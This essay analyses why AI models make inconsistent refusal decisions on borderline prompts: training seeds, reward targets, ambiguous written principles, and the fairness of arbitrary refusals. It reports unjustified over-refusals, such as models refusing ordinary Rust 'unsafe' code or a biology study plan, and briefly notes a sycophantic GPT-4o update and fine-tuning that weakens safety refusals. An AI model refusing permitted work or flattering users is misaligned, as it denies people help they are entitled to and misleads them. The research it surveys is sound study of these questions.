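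The seed seems to matter least for behavior that the training data clearly teaches. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a reasoning test, even though the models always picked the most likely token. But all three learned to reason in Greek, which was the purpose of the training.

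Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a larger change on their logic questions, which asked the model to label each statement true, false or unknown. In one configuration, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labeled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" more often. Its performance on the other two kinds of statement stayed about the same. They attribute the drop to a change in the model's default answer rather than in its ability to reason. A model's default choice between helping and declining might shift in the same way, although they did not test this.

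### Reinforcement learning with different seeds

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model learns from responses it samples itself. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If every response in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

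Suppose a model refuses the padlock question 90% of the time, and the reward depends only on whether it refuses. The chance that all eight responses in a group are refusals is 43%, and such a group provides no information about whether answering would score higher. At a refusal rate of 99%, the chance is 92%. One run may therefore sample a rewarded answer early by chance and reinforce it, while another rarely samples one.

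This problem appeared in *Why2Speak*, in which Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. With groups of eight, about 15 of every 16 groups initially produced no update. More varied sampling and larger groups reduced this to about 3 in 16, but the model's decisions didn't improve.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the model's written reasoning affects its decision. They cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how often the decision changed, then did the same after replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If filler changes more decisions than the cut does, the content of the half left after the cut must matter. In three runs that rewarded correct decisions and differed only in their seeds, the gaps between the two rates were +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 percentage points.

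The effect was statistically significant in every run, but its sign changed between runs. A researcher with only the first run would have concluded that the content of the reasoning helps preserve the decision, the opposite of what the second run suggested. The significance tests treated the test conversations as the sample, so they supported a conclusion about one trained model, whereas drawing a conclusion about the training method requires a sample of runs. A second reward, meant to make the model rely more on its reasoning, gave gaps of +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points, which overlap with those of the first reward.

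Other studies found more stable total scores. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of standard reinforcement learning on programming tasks had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, and every run of a better training method beat all three. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to find items on a computer screen, three GRPO runs differed by at most 0.9 points. Within each study, the runs started from the same model. Because the scores are totals, the runs may have succeeded on somewhat different tasks.

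The training method may also affect how much the seed matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran each of five training sequences with three seeds and measured the models' agreement with the US Democratic Party. The main pattern held for all three seeds. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, generally made results less sensitive to the seed. When group relative policy optimization (GRPO) followed DPO, the effect depended on the model and the measure.

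### What is known about refusals

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most direct evidence in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers, which tends to weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset five times, with different random seeds, and tested every resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another.

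That gap means at least about 40 of the 440 requests got a different result. The true number may be much higher, because requests that changed in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the changes come from sampling, since the models responded at a temperature of 0.7. But even if each response independently had a 78% chance of compliance, five tests of a single model would typically span only about five points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nine. However, this is the widest of many gaps in the study, so it exaggerates the usual effect.

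Over-refusal may vary more between training runs than refusal of clearly harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in three ways, with two seeds for each. Between seeds at the same stage of training, the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 points, while over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8 points, or 20 prompts if the test used all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts. This fits Larsen's finding that decisions vary most where the harm is unclear, but two seeds are too few to establish that over-refusal varies more.

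Pretraining may matter more than these studies of later stages suggest. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that which prompts a model refuses depends far more on its pretraining run than on its post-training seed. Differences from pretraining can also stay hidden until a later stage, though the evidence for this comes from varying the data rather than the seed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested six versions of a model whose pretraining differed only in the last portion of the data. They refused harmful requests at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. After DPO, the version whose final data emphasized safety refused significantly more often than four of the others did.

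None of this research measures how often the leading models of 2026 would decide borderline prompts differently if their developers trained them again, and outsiders can't repeat that training.

### Separating training differences from sampling noise

A comparison of two training runs mixes real differences between the models with each model's chance variation across repeats of the same prompt. Suppose two runs produce models that behave identically, and both refuse a certain prompt half the time. If a tester gives each model that prompt five times, their measured refusal rates will typically differ by about 30 percentage points.

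In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They trained a small language model on 1,023 mathematics problems with five seeds and listed the problems that each model solved at most 10% of the time. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on at least one. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.751 between lists from different training runs and 0.798 between lists from two tests of the same model. Testing one model twice therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds (0.202 out of 0.249).

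Most of the disagreement involved problems near the 10% threshold, where one more correct answer could move a problem off the list. Chakma and colleagues estimate that two tests of the same model would have an overlap of 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem, 0.73 with 16, 0.88 with 128 and 0.90 with about 242. The 81% applies to this model, threshold and set of problems, and the share for refusals could differ. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any comparison of seeds that never tests the same model twice.

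How researchers combine runs can matter even more. Across the same five runs, a rule that labeled a problem unlearnable and dropped it if it earned no reward in at least one run selected 228 problems, while a rule that required no reward in all five selected 74. Likewise, as a developer adds runs, the list of prompts that a model refuses in every run will tend to shrink, and the list of those it refuses in at least one will tend to grow.

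For refusals, a tester can avoid thresholds and correct for sampling noise directly. Suppose runs A and B refuse a prompt with probabilities a and b. The real difference between them is (a − b)², which is also how much more often responses from different runs disagree than responses from the same run do, on average. The tester doesn't know a and b, only the shares of refusals r and s among k responses from each run. Squaring r − s gives too large a result on average, because sampling noise also pushes r and s apart. The corrected estimate is

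(r − s)² − [r(1 − r) + s(1 − s)]/(k − 1)

If run A refuses 14 times out of 20 and run B refuses 8 times out of 20, the squared difference in their refusal rates is 0.09. Subtracting the correction of about 0.024 gives an estimate of 0.066. The estimate for a single prompt is rough and can even be negative, so the tester should average it over many prompts. Half of that average, taken over all pairs of runs, estimates the between-run part of the variance. This would be 0.21 for the Lottery model and zero for the Coin and List models.

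### A two-arm test

Even a careful measurement of this kind wouldn't show whether population-level targets cause the variation. That takes an experiment with two groups of training runs, or arms, that differ only in the target. The controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues is a partial precedent, because it varied only the method of safety training. But neither method trained a model on a bare total. A test of totals could work as follows:

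1. Collect 1,000 borderline prompts and have a fixed panel of people label each one "refuse" or "answer". Suppose they choose "refuse" for 30%. Set aside 500 prompts for testing, with the same share of each label.
2. Train both arms from the same starting model on the other 500 prompts, with the same KL penalty and number of updates. In the total arm, the reward depends only on how close the refusal rate of each batch is to 30%. In the label arm, each response earns a reward if it matches the label for its prompt.
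3. Repeat each arm with five seeds.
4. Sample 40 responses to every test prompt from each of the ten models, which makes 200,000 responses.
5. Calculate the within-prompt, between-run and between-prompt parts of the variance for each arm.

For the total arm, RLHF theory predicts that, with a KL penalty, the best way to change the average refusal rate is to multiply every prompt's odds of refusal by the same factor. For example, doubling the odds raises one prompt from 10% to 18% and another from 40% to 57%, so their average rises from 25% to about 38%. This solution is unique, so runs that reached it would give every prompt the same refusal probability, and the remaining randomness would be between repeated samples of the same prompt. If the penalty is weak or training is erratic, different runs may reach 30% by refusing different prompts, which would appear as between-run variance. In the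 label arm, a large enough reward should push the refusal rate on each training prompt close to 0% or 100%. The test prompts would show whether runs are as consistent on new requests or generalize from the labels differently.

If within-prompt and between-run variance were equally low in both arms, the starting model would probably determine most of the decisions, and the target would have little effect. To check whether this result depends on the starting model used, researchers could repeat both arms with several models that differ only in their pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues released 15 such models, though they are much smaller than current chatbots.

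Five runs per arm would not be enough to compare overall scores. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × s/d]²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference that the researchers want to detect. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of five points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a difference of five points takes 16 runs per arm, and a difference of two points takes 99. The variance parts need fewer runs because they average over hundreds of prompts. This advantage shrinks if the runs differ mainly in their general caution, since the results for all the prompts then move together.

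The judge that labels the responses should also be checked. If it mislabels a random 5% of responses, the correction for sampling noise removes the false disagreement this causes. But the errors also shrink every real difference in refusal rates by a tenth, so the estimated between-run variance comes out 19% too low. Errors tied to writing style are a bigger problem. If one run learns to open its answers with an apology and the judge labels all of those answers as refusals, that run would seem to decide differently from another run that differs only in style. People who don't know which run or arm a response came from should therefore read a random sample of responses, as well as the responses to the prompts on which the runs seem to differ most.

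## How far do written principles settle borderline cases?

Written principles can supply a reason for a particular decision, but they leave many borderline cases unsettled. Developers write principles such as "don't help with illegal activity" and train models to follow them. When all the relevant principles favor the same response, a model that applied them correctly would have a reason for each refusal, even if its developer measured success only by a refusal rate. On borderline prompts, the principles may conflict, have no bearing on the choice or allow more than one reading.

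### How principles enter training

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model with a written list of principles in place of many human judgments. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model responds to harmful requests, then criticizes and revises each response using one principle drawn at random from the list. In the second, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better follows another randomly drawn principle. These choices serve as the preferences for reinforcement learning.

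Training averages over many comparisons, so the random draws don't by themselves make the trained model's decisions random. But the averaging makes a decision depend on how many principles are on each side. Suppose ten of 20 principles favor refusing the padlock question and ten favor answering it. The comparisons split evenly, so the two responses earn equal rewards. If the developer rewrites one cautious principle as three that mean much the same, 12 of 22 principles favor refusing. With β at 0.1 and a starting refusal rate of 50%, the ideal model then refuses 86% of the time.

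### When principles agree, conflict or don't apply

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much discretion principles leave to the people or models that apply them. Given two responses to the same prompt, they ask which one each principle favors, if either. There are three possible results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other.
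- Conflict: at least one principle favors each response.
- Indifference: no principle favors either response.

Written principles can conflict. For example, "be helpful" favors giving instructions for opening the padlock, while "don't help with illegal activity" may favor suggesting a locksmith. Whoever chooses between the responses has to decide which principle matters more. When the principles favor neither response, there may still be a reason to choose one, but it can't come from the principles.

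Adding more principles doesn't solve this. Suppose each principle independently has a 10% chance of favoring one response in a pair and a 2% chance of favoring the other. Consensus would rise from 44% of pairs with five principles to 63% with 21, but it would fall to 30% with 60 because the principles would conflict on 70% of pairs.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from an earlier project that asked the public what rules a chatbot should follow. They used two public datasets of response pairs that people had compared: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). GPT-4o judged which response each principle favored. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs and either agreed or favored neither response on the rest.

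The researchers then measured how often the person or model choosing between the responses went against the consensus in the consensus cases, a rate they call "discretion arbitrariness". For the human labels it was 28.9% in HH and 14.4% in PKU. PKU also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, with rates of 20.0% and 14.0%.

These rates don't mean that people chose at random that often. The labelers hadn't seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. Someone who went against the consensus may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. The consensus may also have been weak, since a single principle counts as a consensus when the other 20 favor neither response. Or GPT-4o may have misjudged which response a principle favored. GPT-4o's own rate was below 1%, which is unsurprising because it was compared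 with its own judgments.

Buyl and colleagues estimated how highly each person or model ranks each principle when principles conflict. They counted how often one principle won against another, then fitted a score to each, as chess ratings are fitted to game results. A principle that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their conflicts. In HH, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty had the highest priority in the human labels, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech had a low priority, though no principle won every time.

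These priorities are averages too. Avoiding cruelty may beat helpfulness in 73% of conflicts without anything relevant distinguishing the other 27%.

### Why reward models matched people and language models didn't

To compare two rankings, Buyl and colleagues counted the share of pairs of principles that the rankings put in opposite orders. The result is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones. The table compares each model with the general human preferences:

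| Model | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Priority mismatch, HH | Priority mismatch, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
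| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models came fairly close to the human priorities, but the small language models trained with them did not. Buyl and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem. It may be partly because the two kinds of model learn different tasks. The test involves choosing the better of two responses, which is what a reward model learns to predict, whereas RLHF trains a language model to write responses.

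The figures fit this explanation, since RLHF barely changed the language models' results on either measure. In HH, Llama went against the consensus on about two thirds of the pairs where it stated a preference. Random choice would do so about half the time, so something systematic was probably wrong with how Llama made these comparisons. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the responses these models write follow human priorities.

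Razeghi (2026) makes this point more generally in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. A fixed pair of responses can't show how often a model would ask a clarifying question, give partial help or refuse when it writes its own response. How far the failure rate on fixed responses can differ from the rate on the model's own responses depends on how different the two sets are. If their probability distributions overlap by 80%, the rates can differ by up to 20 percentage points.

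### Arbitrary choice or misreading?

Razeghi approaches principles through hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which holds that people understand a general rule partly by applying it to particular cases. Even a clearly written principle may therefore not settle how it applies. Razeghi thus accepts that people must use judgment when principles conflict or don't favor any response. When the principles agree, Razeghi would more likely describe a choice against them as misreading or ignoring the text.

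A misread principle needs a different remedy from a conflict between principles. If a labeler prefers a racist response although every relevant principle favors the other one, a reviewer can point to those principles and correct the label. If two principles conflict, rereading them won't settle the label, and someone must decide which has priority. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle prevailed, as judges do in written opinions, so that others can review the decision.

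However, "misreading" fits the human labels in this study poorly, because the labelers never received the list of principles and so couldn't have misread or ignored it. The term would fit better if a developer gave labelers the principles, asked them to apply each one, and found that they chose against the consensus.

### Rules with more than one reading

A single principle can produce conflicting decisions even when no other principle is involved. Under a narrow reading of "don't help with illegal activity", a model may explain how to open a padlock, because opening one isn't illegal in itself. Under a broad reading, it should refuse, because burglars could use the same instructions.

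He and colleagues measured this kind of ambiguity. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into rules of the form "Your response must...". They then asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether the responses in 5,000 conversations complied with a rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots.

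Their measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share p of judges finds that a response complies, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a split of four to one gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the tested conversations. For two of these rules, at least one judge dissented on more than 85%. One required a response to recognize a right to equal treatment, and the other required it to show a desire only for humanity's benefit. Like the ambiguity measure in research on classifiers, this count includes cases where only one judge dissented. The conversations were ordinary ones rather than ones chosen to be borderline.

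One remedy is to prescribe a method of interpretation. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions for judge models, based on methods US judges use to read statutes. One is to read the rule narrowly, another is to read it broadly, and the other ten are more specific. They tested these on the five rules with the most disagreement. For all five, average entropy was highest or close to highest when the judge models received no instruction. Many of the methods helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

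Allowing fewer methods of interpretation can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can only reduce it. Suppose 11 methods lead to "complies" and one leads to "doesn't comply", for an entropy of 0.41. If the developer keeps only two methods, one from each side, the entropy rises to 1. Entropy can't rise if the developer keeps a single method and every judge applies it identically, but someone still has to justify choosing the narrow reading of a rule over the broad one.

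The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. To simulate 12 readers, He and colleagues gave one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the 12 methods in turn. In each of up to ten rounds, a smaller model proposed ten new wordings, and the software kept the one with the least disagreement. In another version, they trained the smaller model with GRPO to reduce disagreement while changing as little of the text as possible.

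They applied this to five rules on which the 12 simulated readers often disagreed. The table shows average entropy on the 5,000 conversations for four of them:

| Original: "Your response must..." | Revised: "Your response must..." | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
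| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights | "not infringe upon anyone's privacy" or the other rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect the right to freedom of thought" and other freedoms | "not contain any content that violates" these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |

An average entropy of 0.413 could mean that one of the 12 readers dissented on every conversation, or that the readers split evenly on 41% of conversations and agreed unanimously on the rest. The rewriting reduced entropy by 72% to 95%. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

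Much of the improvement may come from readers agreeing more often about conversations to which the rule hardly applies. A soup recipe doesn't infringe anyone's privacy, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether it "respects" privacy. The new wording settles that question but not harder ones, such as whether to help someone find an old friend's address. It is also hard to see why "prioritize actions that reduce" risks should be much clearer than "minimize" risks, so that improvement may also come from agreement about unrelated responses.

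Agreement also doesn't show that the readers are right. A rule requiring every response to contain at least 100 words would produce almost no disagreement, but it would be useless for deciding whether to help with a padlock. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a revised rule matches its author's intent. The 12 readers were one model with different instructions, so other models may still disagree about the new wording.

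### Testing a whole specification

A model specification combines many principles in one document, so researchers can look for conflicts between them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this on a large scale. The team came from Anthropic, its fellows program and two other organizations. They worked as follows:

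1. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's conversations, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Three models wrote a request for each pair that forces a choice between the two values. They also wrote two more versions, in which the user clearly leans toward one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios.
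3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded.
4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described possible responses on a scale from 0, strongly against a value, to 6, strongly for it. The researchers then used this scale to score the 12 actual responses.
5. They calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement.

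Disagreement counted as high if it was at least 1.5, the value produced by six scores of 5 and six scores of 2. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

To find out whether gaps in a specification could explain this, Zhang and colleagues checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Three models from different companies judged each response, and the majority decided. The table counts a response as failing if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

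| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five responses pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five models respond in very different ways and all fail, the specification may not allow any acceptable response. Zhang and colleagues found cases where refusing a risky request broke the principle "assume best intentions", while answering it broke a safety principle. If very different responses all pass, the specification doesn't determine which one to give. In one scenario, a user asked how to build self-defense tools. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judge rated all the responses equally compliant.

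The judges often disagreed about what the specification requires. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five responses failed 9.7% of the time when judged by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

Zhang and colleagues found that, on the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models declined potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, and usually explained why and offered an alternative. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse without elaborating. All 12 models refused more often when a request raised a risk of child grooming.

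Some refusals were unjustified. Several larger models refused to write Rust code using "unsafe" types, although "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term in that programming language. Smaller models answered the same request. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this refusal to a separate safety filter rather than to the model.

A consistent refusal can also be hard to justify from the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, partly because, under an example in the Model Spec, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. The comparison is debatable because a tobacco business plan can be entirely accurate, while the essay would have to argue for a false claim. The example settles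 the tobacco case, but people can still disagree about which other requests it covers.

Zhang and colleagues say the models appear to take arbitrary positions when principles conflict. But their test compares one response from each of several models, so it doesn't show whether a model would take the same position again. The models also differ in their pretraining data and other training, and the researchers acknowledge that gaps in the specification may not be the only cause of disagreement. They designed the scenarios to force difficult choices, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

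Even a clear principle doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits models against their developers' published specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec.

### Judgment and predictability in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company writes detailed guidance instead of a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". A model usually doesn't know a user's full situation, and specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts". OpenAI also argues that a more intelligent model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but that intelligence alone can't determine how to trade one value against another.

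The Model Spec therefore combines several kinds of guidance. Users and developers can't override its hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. Defaults apply unless someone asks for something different. For gray areas, it lists considerations to weigh and gives examples of good and bad responses.

The October 29, 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on values and judgment. Its guidance now rests on five values: serving what people actually intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and working carefully. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also removes most of the detailed style guidance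 and adds a section on using context to understand what people want. Firm safety boundaries remain, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

The change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In Mowshowitz's view, it still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character. Mowshowitz also notes that the five values frequently conflict. The revised Model Spec recognizes one such tension, warning against both following instructions only literally and having a model privately decide what someone "really" wants.

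Flexible judgment can make decisions better on average but less predictable. Suppose a fixed rule for questions about locks gives the wrong decision on 20% of requests, always the same ones. A model that uses its own judgment has an independent 10% chance of error on each attempt at any request. Judgment halves the error rate, but two attempts at the same request produce different decisions 18% of the time, which never happens under the rule. The rule's errors consistently fall on the same people, such as trainee locksmiths who need more detail than it allows.

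A more capable model could decide more consistently when a request has a correct decision. With a 1% chance of error, two attempts at the same request would differ only about 2% of the time. When two values conflict and reasonable people rank them differently, greater capability doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to one answer. The model might still decide consistently, but only because of a priority that its developer chose or that training happened to produce.

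Law offers a compromise between fixed rules and open judgment. A court can apply a broad standard to a new case, and its decision then guides later ones. He et al. point out that appeals and published opinions also keep courts' interpretations in check, and that Constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution and to case law, and the spec's examples can work like precedents. A worked example about a padlock could make decisions on similar requests more consistent without a rule for every type of lock.

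Examples help settle borderline cases only if they cover difficult ones. OpenAI says it aims to choose hard prompts near an important boundary, but Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

OpenAI's test of whether its models follow the Model Spec can't show how predictable they are, because it samples only one response to each prompt. OpenAI has GPT-5 Thinking grade that response five times from 1 to 7, then converts the median grade into a pass or a fail. Repeating the grading only reduces the effect of inconsistency in the grader.

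## Is an arbitrary response wrong if the totals are right?

An arbitrary refusal can be unfair even when a model's refusal rate is exactly what its developer intended, but philosophers disagree about whether the arbitrariness itself wrongs anyone. Suppose two students, Mira and Tom, are writing about home safety and send the same chatbot identical messages, asking which household cleaners give off a dangerous gas when mixed and how much gas they produce. Any safety leaflet covers the first half of the question. The second half makes it borderline, because the amount is useful both for assessing a danger and for creating one. The chatbot answers Mira and refuses Tom, solely because of a random draw.

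### Like cases and reasons

Tom can complain that the chatbot should treat like cases alike, and also that a refusal should rest on a reason someone could give him.

Resolving one complaint can leave the other unresolved. If the chatbot had refused Mira too, it would have treated them alike, but this would have left her worse off without helping Tom, who would still want to know the reason. If the chatbot told him that the amounts could help a poisoner, that might be a good reason, but it would apply equally to Mira's message, so it wouldn't explain why she got an answer. If it justified refusing Tom, then answering Mira was a mistake.

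So if only one decision was correct, one of the students got the wrong one, and the complaint is about an error. The complaint is about arbitrariness alone only if either decision would have been acceptable.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining if that seems prudent, but requires it to be open about the fact that it isn't helping. Withholding reasons can be justified, since an exact explanation might show someone how to reword a harmful request. But Tom then can't tell whether the model had a reason.

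### Does one arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in 2022 that a single arbitrary decision generally doesn't wrong the person it affects. They wrote about employers and lenders who use algorithms, and considered several things a rejected applicant might mean by "arbitrary".

The applicant might mean that the decision was unpredictable or that it followed no rule. Creel and Hellman think people have a right to predictability only in special cases, such as when an employer has promised to use certain criteria. And an algorithm does follow a rule, even if the rule includes a lottery.

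The remaining complaint is that the method serves the decision maker's own goals badly. A lender that rejects reliable borrowers, for example, loses money. But this wrongs the borrowers only if the lender owes them a duty to pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty.

They give the same answer to the demand that like cases be treated alike. Two people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike to a widget factory but not to a basketball team. If the factory's software picks only one of them, the complaint is again that the software does its job badly, and they have already rejected that complaint.

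Creel and Hellman accept that some decisions wrong people, such as rejecting someone because of race, but they say the wrong comes from something other than arbitrariness. Two variations on Tom's case show this. If the developer had promised that its chatbot would answer safety questions, and Tom had paid for it on that basis, he could complain of a broken promise. If he had already mixed two cleaners and was coughing, the refusal would wrong him because he urgently needed help, and it would wrong him just as much if the chatbot refused everyone.

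Their argument fits a chatbot less well than a lender, because developers present chatbots as acting in the user's interest. Creel and Hellman's reply is that if a decision maker has a duty to serve someone, the wrong lies in failing that duty. This reply works when the duty determines what to do, but not when either decision would fulfill it. For example, a teacher who gives two identical essays different grades is unfair to one student, even if each grade would be defensible alone.

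Unlike grades, though, a chatbot's answers usually don't compare people with each other. Mira's answer leaves Tom no worse off than if she had never asked. His complaint would be much stronger if they were competing for a prize. Without competition, urgency or a promise, he has lost little more than some time.

### The same refusal everywhere

Creel and Hellman think the moral problem changes when the same arbitrary decision repeats across many institutions. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does little harm to those without them, who can apply elsewhere. But if most employers use the same screening software, a person it misjudges may be unable to find work. The software could have equal error rates for every demographic group and still reject the same people every time.

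They object more to the exclusion than to its arbitrariness. Shutting someone out of a whole area of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A rule that serves employers well has some justification, but that may not be enough if the harm is great.

This makes a uniform model worse than a varying one in one respect. Suppose 1,000 students each have a different harmless question and try it on ten chatbots, each of which refuses 30% of the questions. If all ten chatbots run the same consistent model, 300 students get ten refusals and the other 700 get none. If each chatbot decides independently at random, a student's chance of ten refusals is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Both arrangements produce about 3,000 refusals, but in the second, every student almost certainly gets an answer from at least one chatbot.

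Creel and Hellman therefore recommend adding randomness. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One classifier recommends all ten except Juan, and an equally accurate one recommends all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first classifier, Juan never gets an interview. Choosing between the two classifiers at random for each decision gives both applicants a chance. An ensemble vote would instead make decisions more uniform.

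How much this matters for chatbots depends on how complete the exclusion is and how important the help is. The models in *RefusalBench* differed so widely that a biologist refused by one can often turn to another. Tom may not have that option if his school allows only one chatbot. Competition between developers may not be enough either, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, as Creel and Hellman point out. Askell and Carlsmith recognize a related danger within one system. They say Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgment partly because its errors can be "duplicated across conversations."

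### When is a lottery fair?

Some philosophers argue that chance can be the fairest way to decide. In the 1990 essay "Fairness", John Broome defines a claim as a reason for someone to have a good because it is owed to them, and he distinguishes claims from other reasons. In his view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, giving it to one leaves the other's claim unsatisfied. A lottery gives each an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the medicine. Other considerations, such as how much good the medicine would do, can still outweigh fairness.

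Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson applied this thinking to machine learning in 2024. They argued that allocating scarce resources fairly with a model often requires randomness. A fixed cutoff gives nothing to the people just below it, although they have claims too.

In Tom's case, nothing is scarce, because the chatbot can answer Mira without taking anything away from him. If both have a claim to an answer, it can answer both, and if the danger is too great, it can refuse both. Broome's argument therefore gives no reason to choose between them by lottery.

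A shared limit on harm could make answers scarce, as in the earlier harm budget example, where the best plan was to answer one prompt half the time. Suppose 1,000 people send Tom's question, every answer carries the same expected harm, and the developer's limit allows only 500 answers. Giving each person a 50% chance of an answer is then fairer than answering the first 500, which would favor people who happened to ask early, so Tom's refusal would be the result of a fair draw.

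He could still object to the limit. The developer chose it, and if the harms simply add up, the 501st answer is no worse than the first. If the benefit of one answer outweighs its expected harm, the same is true of all 1,000. The lottery is needed only because of the limit, so it is no more justified than the limit is. A limit caused by a shortage of human reviewers would be more like Broome's single dose.

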